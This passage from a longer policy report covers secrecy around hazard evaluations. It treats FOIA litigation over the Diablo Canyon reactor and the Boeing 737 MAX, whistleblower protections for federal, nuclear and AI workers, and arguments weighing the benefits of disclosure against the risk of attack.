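The group got a list of the documents the staff had relied on and an index of the FOIA exemptions claimed for them, and the NRC appointed a presiding officer to check the claims. But the group lost when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit. In his 2011 opinion, Thomas held that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing, so the NRC could decide whether to hold one. He accepted that the group's lawyer and expert might have the right security clearances, but this did not affect his ruling. He also accepted the staff's assurance to the Commission that they knew about the fire scenarios and that these did not change their conclusion.

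This ruling makes the 2006 victory much less useful. The public may tell the NRC its concerns about an attack, but only the NRC can tell whether its staff have dealt with them properly. There were good reasons to keep the scenarios from the general public, but it is harder to see why an expert with a clearance, bound by a protective order, was too great a risk. The court did not require the NRC to explain that in any detail.

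The group also did not dispute the exemptions, so the judges assumed that every document was properly withheld. One of them was Exemption 2, which the Supreme Court narrowed about three weeks later in *Milner*. That decision might have opened some of the documents to challenge, but it would not have affected those protected by classification or statute.

The 2006 ruling led the Department of Energy to consider deliberate attacks in its environmental reviews across the country. The NRC did so only for sites in the Ninth Circuit's territory, and a different federal appeals court accepted the NRC's narrower view of the law in 2009. The Ninth Circuit restated its 2006 position on security and public participation in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016).

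### The Boeing 737 MAX

A passenger group had even less success with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, and the FAA then grounded the model. Most of the causes it identified involved flight-control software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down after a single faulty sensor reading. Boeing later admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that it had deceived the FAA about when the software could activate.

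While the FAA was deciding whether Boeing's repairs were good enough, Flyers Rights Education Fund requested the documents the agency was relying on, and then sued. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them under Exemption 4, as confidential commercial information from Boeing. The agency let the plane fly again in November 2020, and the appeals court in Washington ruled against Flyers Rights on 30 June 2023.

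In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Tatel (2023) rejected all four of the group's arguments. The group first argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy, because the FAA's head had promised transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The court held that these general promises did not commit the FAA to releasing these documents.

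The group's second argument was that the FAA had written some of the comments itself, so it had not "obtained" them from Boeing. The court replied that an agency may withhold its own words if they would reveal a company's confidential data. This is the most worrying part of the decision for anyone who wants to read a regulator's findings. Tatel said that an agency can often release part of such comments, and the FAA had released two documents of comments with redactions. But he let the FAA withhold two others completely.

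Flyers Rights also argued that the methods Boeing used to show that the plane met the regulations had become secret law. The court disagreed, because the methods were specific to this aircraft and bound nobody else. Finally, the group argued that the FAA could have removed only the confidential passages and released the rest. Courts presume that an agency has released everything it can unless the requester produces some evidence otherwise. Flyers Rights had none, and would have struggled to find any without seeing the documents. The FAA supported its decision with a Vaughn index and sworn statements, including one from a Boeing paralegal who said that even the tables of contents would give competitors a "roadmap" to the company's methods.

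Six aviation safety experts supported the group, but the trial court had already held that the documents' importance to the public was irrelevant under Exemption 4, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). On 3 December 2020, the group had separately petitioned against the FAA's decision to let the plane fly, according to Stinson's *DC Circuit is Considering Issuance of an Emergency Order*. The decision was already two weeks old, so the group could not test the evidence before the FAA acted on it.

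### Why some groups got the records

Being parties to a live proceeding gave interveners considerable leverage. In 1972 the AEC needed their cooperation because objections at individual reactors could have stopped its whole licensing programme. A FOIA plaintiff has no such leverage. Flyers Rights could not delay the FAA's decision by requesting documents, and the Critical Mass campaigners could not delay anything by requesting the nuclear industry's safety reports. Protect Democracy also lacks leverage in its suit over the government's AI review framework, because there is no licensing hearing for it to join.

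Walker gives some evidence that objectors matter even before any secret document comes out. In the 1960s, citizen groups in California fought proposed reactors at Bodega Head and Malibu over earthquake risk, and neither plant was built. Official descriptions of the seismic conditions at a third site, San Onofre, made them sound much like Malibu's, but hardly anybody objected and the reactor got its permit easily. San Onofre was further from homes and from known major faults, so the comparison isn't perfect. But faults near that site also raised concern later, when its owners wanted to build more reactors there.

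Sources inside the agency probably mattered more than any legal right. Two employees, Rosen and Colmar, had put their objections in a memo, and Lauben raised his hand because Cherry had learned enough to ask the right question. Kendall said at the hearing that the laboratories' experts knew more than he did, but that he was free to speak and they weren't. The Mothers for Peace had no such source, and Flyers Rights doesn't seem to have had one either.

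FOIA allows a judge to read the disputed records privately, which could make up for this. In these cases no independent judge did so in a way that affected the result. An officer appointed by the NRC checked the agency's exemptions in the Diablo Canyon case, and Tatel's opinion relies on what the FAA and Boeing said about the documents. Reading a hundred technical documents privately would be slow, but it would have been quite feasible to read the two sets of comments that the FAA withheld completely. In other disputes the threat of a judge's scrutiny was enough. The AEC gave way twice when Cherry threatened to sue, and the NRC settled with PEER over the Oconee records.

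### The complaint about delay and cost

Regulators and companies have long complained that interveners make licensing slow and expensive. The complaint was reasonable in 1971, when each month's delay in starting a new reactor would have cost its owner millions of dollars, and the Indian Point board's doubts could have left billions of dollars' worth of finished plants idle. The national hearing on emergency cooling took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. According to Walker, industry representatives also complained that the AEC's draft rules on building reactors near earthquake faults would create too many opportunities for interveners.

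But the evidence is much better for what delay would have cost than for how much delay interveners caused. The AEC kept the cooling hearing from delaying the seventeen plants by telling its boards to ignore the question. At Malibu, the utility spent three more years on its redesign, partly waiting for the AEC to finish its earthquake rules, and then gave up. Objectors had started that dispute, but a licensing board and the Commission had both found that the design needed more work, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole delay to public participation.

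Disclosure also accounted for little of the expense. Most of those 135 days were spent examining witnesses about whether the cooling systems would work, a question the AEC could have examined more cheaply before issuing the interim standards. During the hearing, Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, told the AEC's chairman that the national laboratories should have been as closely involved in writing the standards as they later were in preparing testimony to defend them.

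## What may a whistleblower disclose, and what protection follows?

A US federal employee who finds evidence of a serious danger can report it to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or to the Office of Special Counsel, even if the evidence is classified, and the agency may not punish the employee for doing so. An employee who goes to the press is protected only if no statute or presidential order forbids the disclosure. A marking such as "Official Use Only" does not count as either. Outside the government, protection varies by industry. A federal law specifically protects nuclear workers, while people who work on AI depend mostly on a California law that took effect in 2026 and on EU rules.

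### Who may receive what

The main law for federal employees is section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, first passed in 1978. It protects employees who disclose information they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can be wrong, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably have reached the same conclusion. An engineer who reports that a flood wall is lower than the expected flood would easily meet this test, but merely thinking the agency has chosen a bad policy would not be enough.

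The table shows when section 2302 protects an employee who meets that test.

| Recipient | Unmarked | Sensitivity marking only | Disclosure banned by statute | Classified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Clearly only if the agency head has designated the supervisor to receive such reports | Only if the agency head has designated the supervisor |
| Inspector general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
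| Office of Special Counsel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it, and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods |
| Press or public | Yes | Yes | No | No |

U.S. law protects employees more clearly when they report classified information to the inspector general than when they report it to their own supervisor. *House Report 115-342* argued for protecting reports to supervisors in national-security work because the government has an interest in resolving such problems within the management chain. The U.S. Code still mentions only people the agency head has designated to receive these reports, not supervisors in general.

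Employees keep their protection whatever their motives, and even if someone had already disclosed the information. But section 2302 restricts only personnel actions, such as dismissals, transfers and poor performance reviews. It gives no immunity from prosecution, a threat Lawrence Criscione faced after he sent Congress marked documents about Oconee.

### The air marshal's text message

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) concerned Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal. Air marshals are armed officers who protect passenger flights for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In July 2003, the government warned of an al Qaeda plot to hijack passenger flights, and the TSA briefed all its marshals in person. A few days later, the agency sent MacLean a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August.

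MacLean thought this was dangerous, and also illegal because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights and gave priority to long non-stop ones. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done. MacLean then told a reporter at MSNBC, who published the story. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back on the flights.

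In September 2004, MacLean appeared on television in disguise to complain about the marshals' dress code, and colleagues recognised his voice. The TSA had not known who made the earlier disclosure, but MacLean admitted to it during the investigation that followed, and the agency fired him for it in April 2006.

The text message contained "sensitive security information", an unclassified category that the TSA can share with airport workers who have no security clearance. The Department of Justice (2014) argued that Congress had ordered the TSA to forbid disclosing such information because publicity could be disastrous. Section 2302 did not protect MacLean if his disclosure was "specifically prohibited by law".

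Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven justices, held that a disclosure banned only by a regulation is not prohibited by "law" under section 2302. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in that section, including once in the same sentence, so it presumably meant something narrower by "law" alone. The section's other exception, for defence and foreign affairs secrets, requires an order from the President, so it would be strange if any agency could create the first exception by itself. Roberts also pointed out that Congress had passed the statute because it didn't trust agencies to regulate their own whistleblowers. On the government's reading, an agency could have avoided the statute by writing a regulation against whistleblowing.

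That left the statute behind the regulation, which told the TSA to "prescribe regulations prohibiting" disclosures that the head of the agency decided would be detrimental to transport security. Roberts concluded that Congress had let the agency create a ban but had not created one itself. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed with him about regulations but thought the word "shall" in the statute made this ban Congress's own. She called the majority's reading formalism and noted that the case would probably have come out differently if Congress had added a few words such as "and such disclosures are prohibited".

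Roberts agreed that Congress could change the result. It could make the TSA's bans override section 2302, or exempt the whole agency, as it has done for the FBI, the CIA and several others. The President could also forbid the disclosures by executive order. The SCOTUSblog headline *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015) is fair, but the protection is fragile if Congress can remove it with one sentence in a statute. The ruling also didn't settle whether MacLean's belief in the danger was reasonable, which the appeals court had left to the employment board.

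The decision matters for hazard evaluations because Roberts distinguished a statute that exempts a record from disclosure under FOIA from one that forbids anyone to disclose it. An agency may therefore be entitled to refuse a record to a requester but unable to fire an employee who gives it to a newspaper. An "Official Use Only" marking is not a statutory ban on disclosure. Even for Safeguards Information, the NRC's protected category for plant security, it is arguable that no statute bans disclosure, because the Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to prohibit it through regulations or orders, much as Congress required the TSA to do. An employee who relied on that argument would take a serious risk, since the Act also provides penalties.

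The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose company data without legal authority. The majority in *MacLean* did not decide how specific a statutory ban must be to remove whistleblower protection, so it did not settle whether a general ban like this one does.

### Nuclear workers and section 211

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, not Section 2302, covers engineers who work for Duke Energy or another private plant owner. Its text, in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, forbids employers to fire or otherwise discriminate against workers who report an alleged violation of nuclear law to the employer, refuse to take part in one, testify before Congress, or help with an enforcement proceeding. It applies to plant owners, licence applicants and their contractors and subcontractors, as well as the NRC and its contractors. It does not list disclosure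 to the press, so a worker who went straight to a newspaper would have to argue that this counted as assisting an action "to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear laws.

The worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles such cases. The worker must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, but need not prove that it was the main reason. This standard favours workers, at least in principle. The employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the worker succeeds, the department must order reinstatement with back pay, and it can add damages. If the department has not issued a final decision within a year, the worker can start afresh in a federal court. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, retaliation can also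 be grounds for denying the company a licence.

By statute, the NRC may not delay action on a substantial hazard because a worker has filed an employment complaint, and it may not treat a failed complaint as a sign that no hazard exists.

Few workers win outright. According to annual figures from OSHA, the agency made 159 determinations on nuclear complaints in the fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

| Outcome | Nuclear complaints | Share | Share under all whistleblower laws OSHA enforces |
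| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA found for the worker | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Settled | 43 | 27% | 24% |
| Dismissed | 91 | 57% | 57% |
| Withdrawn | 17 | 11% | 16% |
| Moved to court | 6 | 4% | 2% |

So nuclear workers do about as well as everyone else. The 1 per cent figure is a poor measure of how many complaints are justified, because an employer with a weak case has good reason to settle before OSHA rules against it. But a settlement doesn't prove retaliation either, since some employers will pay to avoid the cost of a dispute. We can conclude only that 28 per cent of complainants got a favourable finding or a settlement.

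New nuclear whistleblower cases fell from 31 in 2018 to 13 in 2023. The drop could reflect less retaliation or less willingness to complain, and the figures don't show which. Responsibility for nuclear complaints may also move out of OSHA. JD Supra described a proposal for the 2027 fiscal year under which OSHA would keep about two-thirds of its whistleblower staff to handle claims under the general workplace-safety law.

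### Dissent inside the NRC

NRC employees can also record an objection within the agency. They can use the non-concurrence process while a document is under review, as Melanie Galloway did over the Oconee letter. They can file a differing professional opinion after the agency has made a decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* gives the example of an inspector who had no part in the Oconee inspection but disagreed with its report. An employee dissatisfied with the response to a non-concurrence can also file a differing professional opinion.

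The person who files can ask the NRC to publish the final papers, as Lochbaum (2018) notes in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The procedure can therefore make a hidden disagreement public without a leak, but only after the agency has finished with it.

Many employees who used these procedures thought they had suffered for it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covered an internal survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. Three-quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63 per cent felt that colleagues or managers had excluded them from work. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These are the respondents' own accounts, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Still, the NRC's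 enforcement office reported that the inspector general had substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews. An NRC spokesman replied that the head of the risk analysis division had recently filed an objection and kept his job, but this is only one example, and it involves a manager.

The figures for differing professional opinions are much weaker. Utility Dive reported that everyone who answered the 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. But employees file fewer than a dozen such opinions a year, and Lochbaum conceded that "everyone" might have been one person. When he requested the study containing these results under FOIA, the NRC blacked out the percentages to protect the respondents' anonymity. Lochbaum, who already had a complete copy from a confidential source, called this reason bogus because the study named nobody. He probably dismissed it too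 quickly, because if every respondent in a tiny group gave the same answer, anyone who knows that a colleague responded also knows what the colleague said.

Surveys of the whole workforce, with response rates near 80 per cent, are better evidence. In 2015, 68 per cent of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent had heard of someone suffering a negative reaction within the past year for raising a differing view. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* adds that only 15 per cent would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, so that procedure can't be the main safeguard against a suppressed finding.

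Congress later made the NRC account for its response to the reprisal study, which the NRC did in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. Former commissioners, managers and staff discussed the subject again at a workshop in June 2025. The resulting Nuclear Innovation Alliance *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argued for scaling the dissent procedures to the safety significance of the issue. That would save time on minor disputes, but someone has to judge the significance first, and the staff and the company disagreed about the significance at Oconee.

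### Confidentiality agreements

An employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may not know that the law overrides it. Since 2012, Congress has required every federal nondisclosure agreement to state that it does not alter employees' rights to report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. An agency may not enforce an agreement that lacks the statement.

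The NRC neglected the requirement for anti-gag wording for more than a decade. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) found that the agency had never told employees who signed the standard agreement on classified information before July 2013 about the wording, so it could not enforce the agreements of more than 1,800 people. An email to staff would have fixed the problem. The NRC's lawyers had summarised the new law for the commissioners in December 2012 but had not expressly mentioned that all agreements needed the wording. The lapse didn't free anyone to publish secrets, because the criminal law on classified information applies with or without an agreement. The more likely harm was that employees with something to report kept quiet.

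Private AI companies also use such agreements. In May 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI released most former employees from exit terms that had barred them from disparaging the company and put some people's vested shares at risk. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) stated that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging AI workers from going to the government. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley), Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, more cautiously called the companies' use of these agreements "alleged".

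### People who work on AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written for whistleblowers at companies that train the most advanced models. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nor may the developer use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

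The definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably excludes contractors, as well as an engineer who comes across an alarming test result while working on something else. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report violations of law, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule. Neither law gives employees a clear right to disclose information to the press.

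The European Union protects more kinds of people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. For its first eight months, the channel was open to reports of AI Act breaches, but the directive did not yet protect the people who made them.

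The directive also protects people who go public if they first reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It also protects them if they have good reason to fear retaliation for reporting to an authority, or to expect that doing so would achieve little. MacLean, who had already gone to his supervisor and the inspector general, would have had a good argument under such a rule. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, and it does not change the rules on classified information. A tester who finds that a model can help design a weapon has not necessarily found a breach if the developer has met all its duties.

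The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of this gap. Senator Grassley and five colleagues introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial danger, even if no one had broken the law. It would cover former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*).

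Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. They would complain to the Labor Department first and could sue if it did not act. No contract could waive these rights, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill as in committee, with no activity since the referral.

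None of these laws suits outside evaluators well. A developer may hire a testing organisation to examine a model under a confidentiality agreement. If a tester publishes an alarming result, the developer can retaliate without firing anyone, by refusing access to the next model. Reinstatement and back pay would not remedy that. A law for evaluators would have to protect access and future contracts as well as jobs.

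Government staff who see classified test results have no protected way to tell the public, and neither do employees of intelligence contractors. Employees of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could take such a result to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. Their protection for telling Congress would depend on who had classified the result. If the National Security Agency had done so, section 2302 would not protect them, because that agency belongs to the intelligence community. The agency's own employees are not covered by section 2302 and depend on separate rules. A separate provision of the U.S. Code covers employees of intelligence contractors, but it protects disclosures of classified information only if they are lawful.

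### One employee's judgement

The government's main practical argument in *MacLean* was that wide protection would make secrecy depend on the judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. Most of them would not know everything that had led to a security decision. A marshal who sees a cancelled mission can't tell whether the agency has arranged other protection. Similarly, an AI tester might publish a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, to prove how weak they are, without knowing that the developer is days away from fixing them. Nobody can take back such a disclosure once others have copied it. Roberts called the government's concerns legitimate, and Sotomayor complained that the Court had left important decisions to "the whims of individual employees".

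MacLean took a real risk by telling the public during a hijacking alert that marshals would be missing from flights, since any hijackers could also read this. The TSA's quick reversal closed the gap, but he could not have counted on that. But the officials who knew more than he did had left the flights uncovered to save on hotel bills, and they changed their minds only after the story appeared.

The government itself suggested a sensible limit when it accepted that the statute did not require the TSA to stop an employee from revealing that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as the employee didn't say which ones. An engineer could likewise report that a flood would overwhelm a plant's defences without including the drawings, and an AI tester could report that safeguards failed without giving the prompt that defeated them. Omitting such details reduces the damage if a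 whistleblower judges badly, but it also makes the warning easier to dismiss because outsiders can't check it.

The argument about judgement is much weaker against reports to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or a cleared congressional committee, because these don't reveal the details to an attacker. The argument would be more persuasive if those channels were reliable. MacLean went to the inspector general's office without result, and when Criscione went to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the NRC ended up investigating itself.

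## Do the reasons given for secrecy hold up?

Agencies and companies usually defend secrecy about a hazard by claiming that publication would help an attacker, that people report problems more frankly in confidence, or that an unfinished finding would mislead or alarm the public. Each claim sometimes justifies keeping part of a hazard evaluation secret, but none is much of a reason to hide for years that a danger exists. The risk of attack is a good reason to withhold drawings and working methods. Confidentiality probably does bring in more reports from pilots and plant workers, though mostly because it protects their names. The risk of alarm can justify checking a result before publishing it.

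### Attackers and defenders

Many computer experts believe that hiding how a system works does little to protect it, while military officers are taught that disclosure helps the enemy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to work out when each side is right. His answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to repair the weakness or alerting more of them to it.

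| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

The code of widely used software often belongs in the open-source box, because outside programmers can find and fix its flaws. The date of a troop movement belongs in the military box. Information sharing is harder, because the same details help both attackers and defenders, and officials try to reach only the defenders. As Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out, the model ranks each effect as high or low and attaches no numbers. It therefore can't settle a close case.

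Swire thought secrecy worked best against a first attack. Hackers who can easily probe a firewall thousands of times will learn its weaknesses whether or not anyone publishes them. Soldiers attacking a base may get only one attempt, so a hidden defence can still surprise them. On this view, computer and physical security follow the same logic and differ mainly in how often attackers can try and how much they learn each time. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected that people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hacked computer. This difference fits Swire's model quite well, since attackers can keep trying for longer if nobody notices them.

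Attackers cannot practise destroying a particular dam, so its construction details stay useful to them and belong in the military box, where secrecy is justified. The height of a flood wall is harder to classify. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when information cannot reach them without also reaching attackers, and when no chain of command will put the defences in place. The residents and emergency planners around the Oconee plant met the first two conditions. The third was not met, because the NRC could order Duke to build better protection, and this favours secrecy in theory. But Duke had its own study of the higher flood in 1992 and did not finish the protection until 2016, so the chain of command was a poor substitute for telling the public.

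### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies "information hazards", which it defines as risks that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be dangerous, because a competent reader may gain a lot just from learning that something is possible. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to facts that are already public adds to a risk.

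The attention hazard is the best answer to Criscione's complaint that the NRC blacked out distances anyone could find on a map. An attacker has to choose among many targets, and a list of the dams whose failure would endanger a reactor narrows the search. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article urging restraint, makes a similar case about risk assessments that terrorists would find much harder, or impossible, to assemble themselves. The NRC's 2011 study, which covered several plants, fits that description better than a letter about one wall does.

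This argument, though, would rule out nearly every public warning if applied without limits, because warnings are meant to draw attention to danger. Suppression can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An enemy who sees officials hiding information may reasonably infer that it is worth looking for.

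Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information, though he writes that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to do so. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, complain that policy makers typically consider only that sharing anything useful to terrorists is dangerous. They blame this habit for a harmful increase in the amount of information the government keeps private or labels "sensitive but unclassified".

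### Comparing the harms

A simple calculation shows what an official would need to know. Let *p* be the yearly chance of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. Publicity removes a share *r* of that expected loss, because the owner makes repairs sooner or people nearby prepare. It also adds *a* to the yearly chance of an attack, which would cause a loss *M*. Publishing lowers the expected harm when

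*r* · *p* · *L* > *a* · *M*

Suppose a dam above a reactor has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing by accident each year, and a failure would cost $100 billion whether an earthquake or a bomb caused it. If publishing the safety findings cuts the accident risk by 5 per cent, it saves an expected $1 million a year (0.05 × 0.0002 × $100 billion). Publishing is then worthwhile as long as it adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack.

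| Share of accident risk that publicity removes (*r*) | Expected saving per year | Added yearly chance of attack at which publishing stops being worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Any increase at all |
| 1 per cent | $200,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5 per cent | $1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 25 per cent | $5 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The size of the loss barely matters here, because the same water would reach the same reactor whether or not an attacker caused the failure. *L* and *M* therefore cancel, and the rule becomes *r* · *p* > *a*. (An attacker could wait until the lake was full, which would make *M* somewhat larger.) Engineers can also estimate *p* fairly well. The NRC's estimates for a dam like Jocassee ranged from 1 to 3.7 in 10,000, less than a factor of four.

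The added chance of attack, *a*, usually determines the result. Attacks of this kind are too rare to give a reliable rate, so two sensible people could easily disagree about *a* by a factor of a thousand. The share that publicity removes is the next most uncertain number, but researchers can study it.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) cites the legal scholar Geoffrey Stone's warning that cost-benefit analysis of government secrecy is so ambiguous that it quickly becomes "unmanageable". That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have calculated whether to withhold a whole report. The rule is more useful for sorting individual passages, like those in the Oconee records. Even a small added risk of attack is enough to justify withholding the dam diagram, and even a small benefit is enough to justify publishing the yearly chance of failure, so neither decision requires a precise value of *a*.

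The rule has two important gaps. It ignores who bears the loss, although people living below a dam may have a claim to know about the hazard even when the total weighs slightly against telling them. It also leaves out the other reasons for secrecy. If publishing one report made workers stop sending in others, or frightened people into doing something dangerous, those harms would belong on the right-hand side.

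### Software patches

Software provides unusually good evidence about the effects of publicity, because vendors patch thousands of flaws and some flaws become public before the patch is ready. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) compiled records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137 per cent more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

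Nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a reanalysis of the team's 2001–2003 data on the blog The Shape of Code, shows that adjustment can reverse the result. In the raw figures, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger's explanation was that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that private disclosure made patches take about 35 per cent longer, or 63 per cent in an updated model.

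But the author seems to have misread the sign of the coefficients. The blog used a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient means faster patching. The positive coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software in the blog's table agree with the faster patching that Arora and colleagues found. The average effect of private disclosure is also positive, so a rise of 35 per cent would mean that vendors patched private flaws sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the blog's coefficients imply that vendors patched private flaws at about 2.8 times the public rate in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. The model also fitted the data poorly, as the author admitted. The original estimate is still the better evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but the reanalysis doesn't confirm that estimate.

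Attackers can also use disclosures. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis covering 15 months. In about nine of them, attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them, and defenders were ahead in the other six. Some companies didn't or couldn't install patches in time, and the release date of working attack code could shift the advantage to either side. The timing of disclosure therefore matters a lot, especially when attack code is released.

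These results only partly apply to reactors and dams. A software company can send one repair to every customer, whereas Duke had to design and build flood protection. Publicity can speed up a patch by 29 days more easily than it can a construction project, and the slower repair gives an attacker more time. But very few people can attack a dam, while thousands can attack software cheaply from home.

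### Worst-case chemical accidents

Congress faced almost exactly this comparison in 1999. The Clean Air Act required about 15,000 plants that held dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans with the EPA. Each plan described a worst-case accident, including how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA intended to put the plans online, but the FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for the plants whose destruction would threaten the most people.

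In August 1999, President Clinton signed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which temporarily exempted the worst-case data from FOIA. The Act also ordered the government to assess how much internet access to the data would increase the risk of terrorism, and how much public disclosure would encourage companies to reduce the risk of accidents. Congress did not treat the danger itself as a secret, since most companies had to hold a public meeting to summarise their worst cases.

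The Department of Justice concluded in April 2000 that posting the data online would increase the risk of attack. The EPA concluded that disclosure would probably encourage safer plants. It had evidence for this from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factories' chemical releases. Reported releases had fallen by more than 40 per cent in the register's first decade, though regulation and changes in what companies reported could explain part of the fall. Both assessments were essentially qualitative, so officials had no reliable value for *a* or *r*.

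The resulting rule of August 2000 was nevertheless quite sensible. People could read the worst-case data on paper in federal reading rooms around the country. They could look up the plants near their home or workplace, and up to ten others a month, and could take notes but not make copies. An attacker could still visit a reading room, but could no longer sort every plant in the country by the number of people at risk. The rule restricted the national list, the most dangerous part by Bostrom's account of attention hazards, while still letting residents learn about their own neighbourhood. The restriction was still a serious inconvenience, and residents who never heard of the reading rooms got no benefit from them.

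Some plants could avoid the choice between secrecy and disclosure by switching to safer chemicals. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, D.C., quickly replaced its tank cars of chlorine gas with a much safer bleach solution. The change reduced the harm that an accident or an attack could cause, so the plant had little reason to keep its worst-case scenario secret.

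### The H5N1 experiments

The case for withholding a method is stronger when the method can create the danger. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

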